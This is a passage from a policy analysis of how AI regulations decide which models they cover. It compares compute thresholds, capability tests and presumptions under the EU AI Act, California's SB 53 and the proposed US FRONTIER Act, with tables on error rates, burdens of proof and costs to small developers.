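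If the two measures' errors overlap as much as possible, OR catches only 90% of the models it should, the same as the test alone, and AND wrongly covers 5% instead of 0.5%. If the errors never overlap, OR catches every model it should and AND wrongly covers none. Overlap therefore most reduces the benefit for which the legislature chose the rule, which is catching more models with OR or sparing harmless ones with AND. A regulator could measure the overlap only with an agreed list of models that the law should have covered, and no such list exists.

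Developers will also respond to the rule. Under an AND rule, a developer can escape regulation by staying below whichever threshold is easier to avoid. Under an OR rule, it has to stay below both, which is much harder for a company that wants to sell a strong model.

### Capability as the condition, compute as the evidence

Under Article 51(1) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities (point a) or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (point b). Article 51 mentions compute only in paragraph 2, under which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

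The EU law therefore regulates capability and treats compute as evidence of it. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". The developer of a weak model trained on 3 × 10^25 operations can argue that the model doesn't belong in the EU's class. A California developer with a weak model above 10^26 operations can't make that argument under SB 53, which uses an ordinary compute trigger.

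The European Commission's guidelines state that, when weighing this evidence, it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A developer at 2 × 10^26 FLOP should therefore expect more difficulty persuading the Commission than one at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The presumption works in only one direction, since a model trained with less than 10^25 operations is not presumed to be weak. The guidelines' test for whether a model is general-purpose at all works in both directions. A model usually counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video, but its actual abilities can override this either way. For example, a versatile model trained with less compute can still qualify, and a chess program trained with 10^24 operations does not.

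The Act currently presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities only if it was trained with enough compute or is a large modification of a model already in the class. The guidelines imply that the Commission could use a delegated act to add a benchmark score as another basis for the presumption. Developers of efficient models that reach the score with less compute than the threshold would then have to notify the Commission, which they do not have to do now.

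**Designation** is less mechanical. Annex XIII of the Act, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists seven things for the Commission to take into account:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
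- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end-users.

The list has no weights and no rule for combining the criteria. Its only number is a threshold of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. If a model meets that threshold, the Commission must presume that it has a high impact on the market because of its reach. This presumption concerns only one criterion and does not by itself put the model in the class.

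Three of the seven criteria measure what went into the model, and two measure how many people use it. A small, capable model with few users would score low on all five, so the case for designating it would rest on its evaluations and perhaps its inputs and outputs. The reference to biological sequences helps the case for designating a general-purpose model that is also good at biology. It probably does not help with a model that can only design proteins, because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models.

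### Compute and money

American laws and bills mostly combine compute with company size. SB 53, for example, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers above both its compute and revenue thresholds.

The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, has three tiers. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as part of compute, and its dollar amounts cover the previous three years.

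| Tier | Conditions | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
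| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Each tier keeps the duties of the tiers below it. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that it focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models". But the bill uses only compute to measure how advanced a model is when determining who is covered.

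This creates two gaps. A company that spent $20 billion on AI but kept every training run below 10^26 would have no duties, because the revenue and spending tests apply only to developers already in the lowest tier. And a lab with $12 billion in spending but only $40 million in revenue would stay in the lowest tier, although it might have the strongest model. Requiring either high revenue or high spending, instead of both, would close the second gap.

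The bill also makes the compute threshold hard to correct. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking better algorithms into account, but could only raise them. Kaplan's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models makes that restriction look like a serious mistake.

### Who has to prove what

Whether a rule is triggered by compute alone, by either compute or capability, or only by both together, the regulator has to show that the conditions are met. This is easy for compute if the regulator can see the developer's records. Capability is much harder to show, because the developer controls the model and an uncertain test result leaves the model exempt.

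A presumption makes the developer bear this uncertainty. The European Commission says in its guidelines that the developer must produce the evidence against the presumption, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will then assess whether the developer's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Act's rebuttal clause does not include that word, so the Commission may be asking for more than the Act requires, and a developer could well challenge this.

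A developer cannot meet the burden by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model with good safeguards still belongs in the class. This makes sense for a law based on capability, because the duties exist partly to make sure the safeguards work.

Even if the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the developer has to notify it again when the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under Annex XIII. In that case the Commission bears the burden of proof, and the developer's duties start only when the Commission informs it of the designation.

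The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of justifying its strongest measure on the government. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing at which, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings.

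The burden is lighter than it sounds because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, would run the hearing. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order before the final one, and they could overturn the final order only on limited grounds, such as arbitrariness. This process would still be a large improvement on the private letter that restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026.

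### What each structure costs a small developer

OR is the most expensive rule for small developers, because they have to take the test even if they stay below the compute line. Suppose the test consists of four benchmarks at $1,000 each. The $4,000 total is a fifth of the training budget for a firm that spent $20,000 on training, but less than a tenth of a percent for a run of 10^25 operations, which cost roughly $7 million at early-2024 prices. A screening test helps if it is cheap, but it would have to be very cheap if thousands of small firms had to take it.

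A sequence or an AND rule automatically exempts most small developers. Heim and Koessler expected less well-funded developers to gradually cross any fixed compute threshold as computing gets cheaper, which would weaken this protection.

A presumption is hardest on a smaller developer whose model is just above the compute threshold. The developer has to pay for tests and lawyers to show that its model is unremarkable, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. A large company can absorb this burden, and it probably has a model that belongs in the class anyway. Tiers burden smaller developers the least, provided that the lowest tier requires little. The lowest tier in the FRONTIER Act requires reports, which a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can manage.

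### When one measure goes out of date

The next table shows how the results of the invented example change when one measure at a time gets worse and the other rates stay the same. Each cell gives the share of models the rule correctly covers, then the share it wrongly covers.

| What changes | OR | AND or sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% / 14.5% | 72% / 0.5% |
| Efficient training: compute catches only 40% | 94% / 14.5% | 36% / 0.5% |
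| Cheap chips: compute wrongly flags 30% | 98% / 37% | 72% / 3% |
| Weak elicitation: the test catches only 50% | 90% / 14.5% | 40% / 0.5% |
| An outdated, easy test: it wrongly flags 60% | 98% / 62% | 72% / 3% |

An OR rule errs by covering too many models, while an AND rule errs by covering too few. Companies will quickly complain to the legislature if their models are wrongly covered, but nobody will complain about a wrongly exempt model until it causes harm. An AND rule, or a rule that applies the tests in sequence, therefore needs someone to look for the models it misses, for example by testing a random sample from below the compute threshold every year.

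How a presumption breaks down depends on which measure fails. If the test becomes so easy that even weak models score high, no developer can use it to rebut the presumption, and the law becomes an ordinary compute trigger. If testers fail to bring out models' abilities, dangerous models score low and escape regulation. If the compute threshold becomes outdated, efficient models never come under the presumption. The EU's capability condition still applies to them, but it only helps if the Commission finds them.

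If each tier of regulation has its own test, an outdated threshold affects only that tier's duties. The FRONTIER Act lacks this protection because all its tiers depend on the same compute threshold.

### Matching the structure to the duty

In the example, the OR rule correctly covers 52 more models than the AND rule but wrongly covers 252 more, or about five for each one it correctly adds. OR is therefore worthwhile if the benefit of applying a duty to a model that needs it is at least five times the burden of applying it to a harmless one. The ratio rises as dangerous models become rarer. If the law should cover only 20 of the 2,000 models, OR wrongly covers about 53 more for each one it correctly adds.

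A notification requirement meets even the stricter standard, because a short form takes very little work to complete. An audit that takes months may not meet it, and blocking a release certainly requires better evidence than one crude measure.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly gives different roles to compute, capability and risk thresholds, which it argues "are not substitutes for each other". Compute is the furthest from actual harm, so it should be used to identify models for further scrutiny and some precautions, while capability and estimated risk help decide whether a high-stakes step may go ahead. Heim and Koessler add that a developer should be able to drop a precaution based on compute if it later proves unnecessary.

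| Duty | Suitable structure | Who should have to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying the regulator | OR: planned compute or a forecast of high capability | Nobody, since the developer only reports |
| Protecting the weights | A presumption from compute or a forecast, which a later test can lift | The developer, to end the duty |
| Full audits and outside evaluation | A sequence with a low compute line and sampling below it | The regulator, using a test that it controls |
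| Safeguards against a particular danger | A dangerous-capability test, however the regulator found the model | The developer, once its model is near the line |
| Blocking or withdrawing a model | A direct finding of serious risk, with no minimum compute | The government |

A regulator deciding whether to block a model can avoid mistakes better by requiring more evidence of danger, such as a repeat test by a second evaluator, than by adding a compute condition. Requiring a model to meet both the compute and capability conditions (AND) produces the fewest false positives, but it would exempt every efficient model below the compute threshold, however dangerous.

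Safeguards that the EU disregards when it classifies a model should count when regulators decide whether to restrict access to it, because a model that is dangerous without them may be safe enough to sell with them. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the Secretary issue an order that applies only while certain safeguards are missing. In the EU, the Commission has been able to restrict access to models since August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but crossing 10^25 operations is not enough on its own to trigger a restriction.

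The FRONTIER Act places the burden correctly for this duty but keeps the compute condition. Its emergency power applies only to frontier models, so the Secretary generally could not use it against a dangerous model trained on fewer than 10^26 operations. That would not necessarily benefit the model's developer. The bill makes its procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but models below the compute threshold don't get that protection. Officials could probably still use export controls against them without the hearing, the written findings or the 90-day limit.
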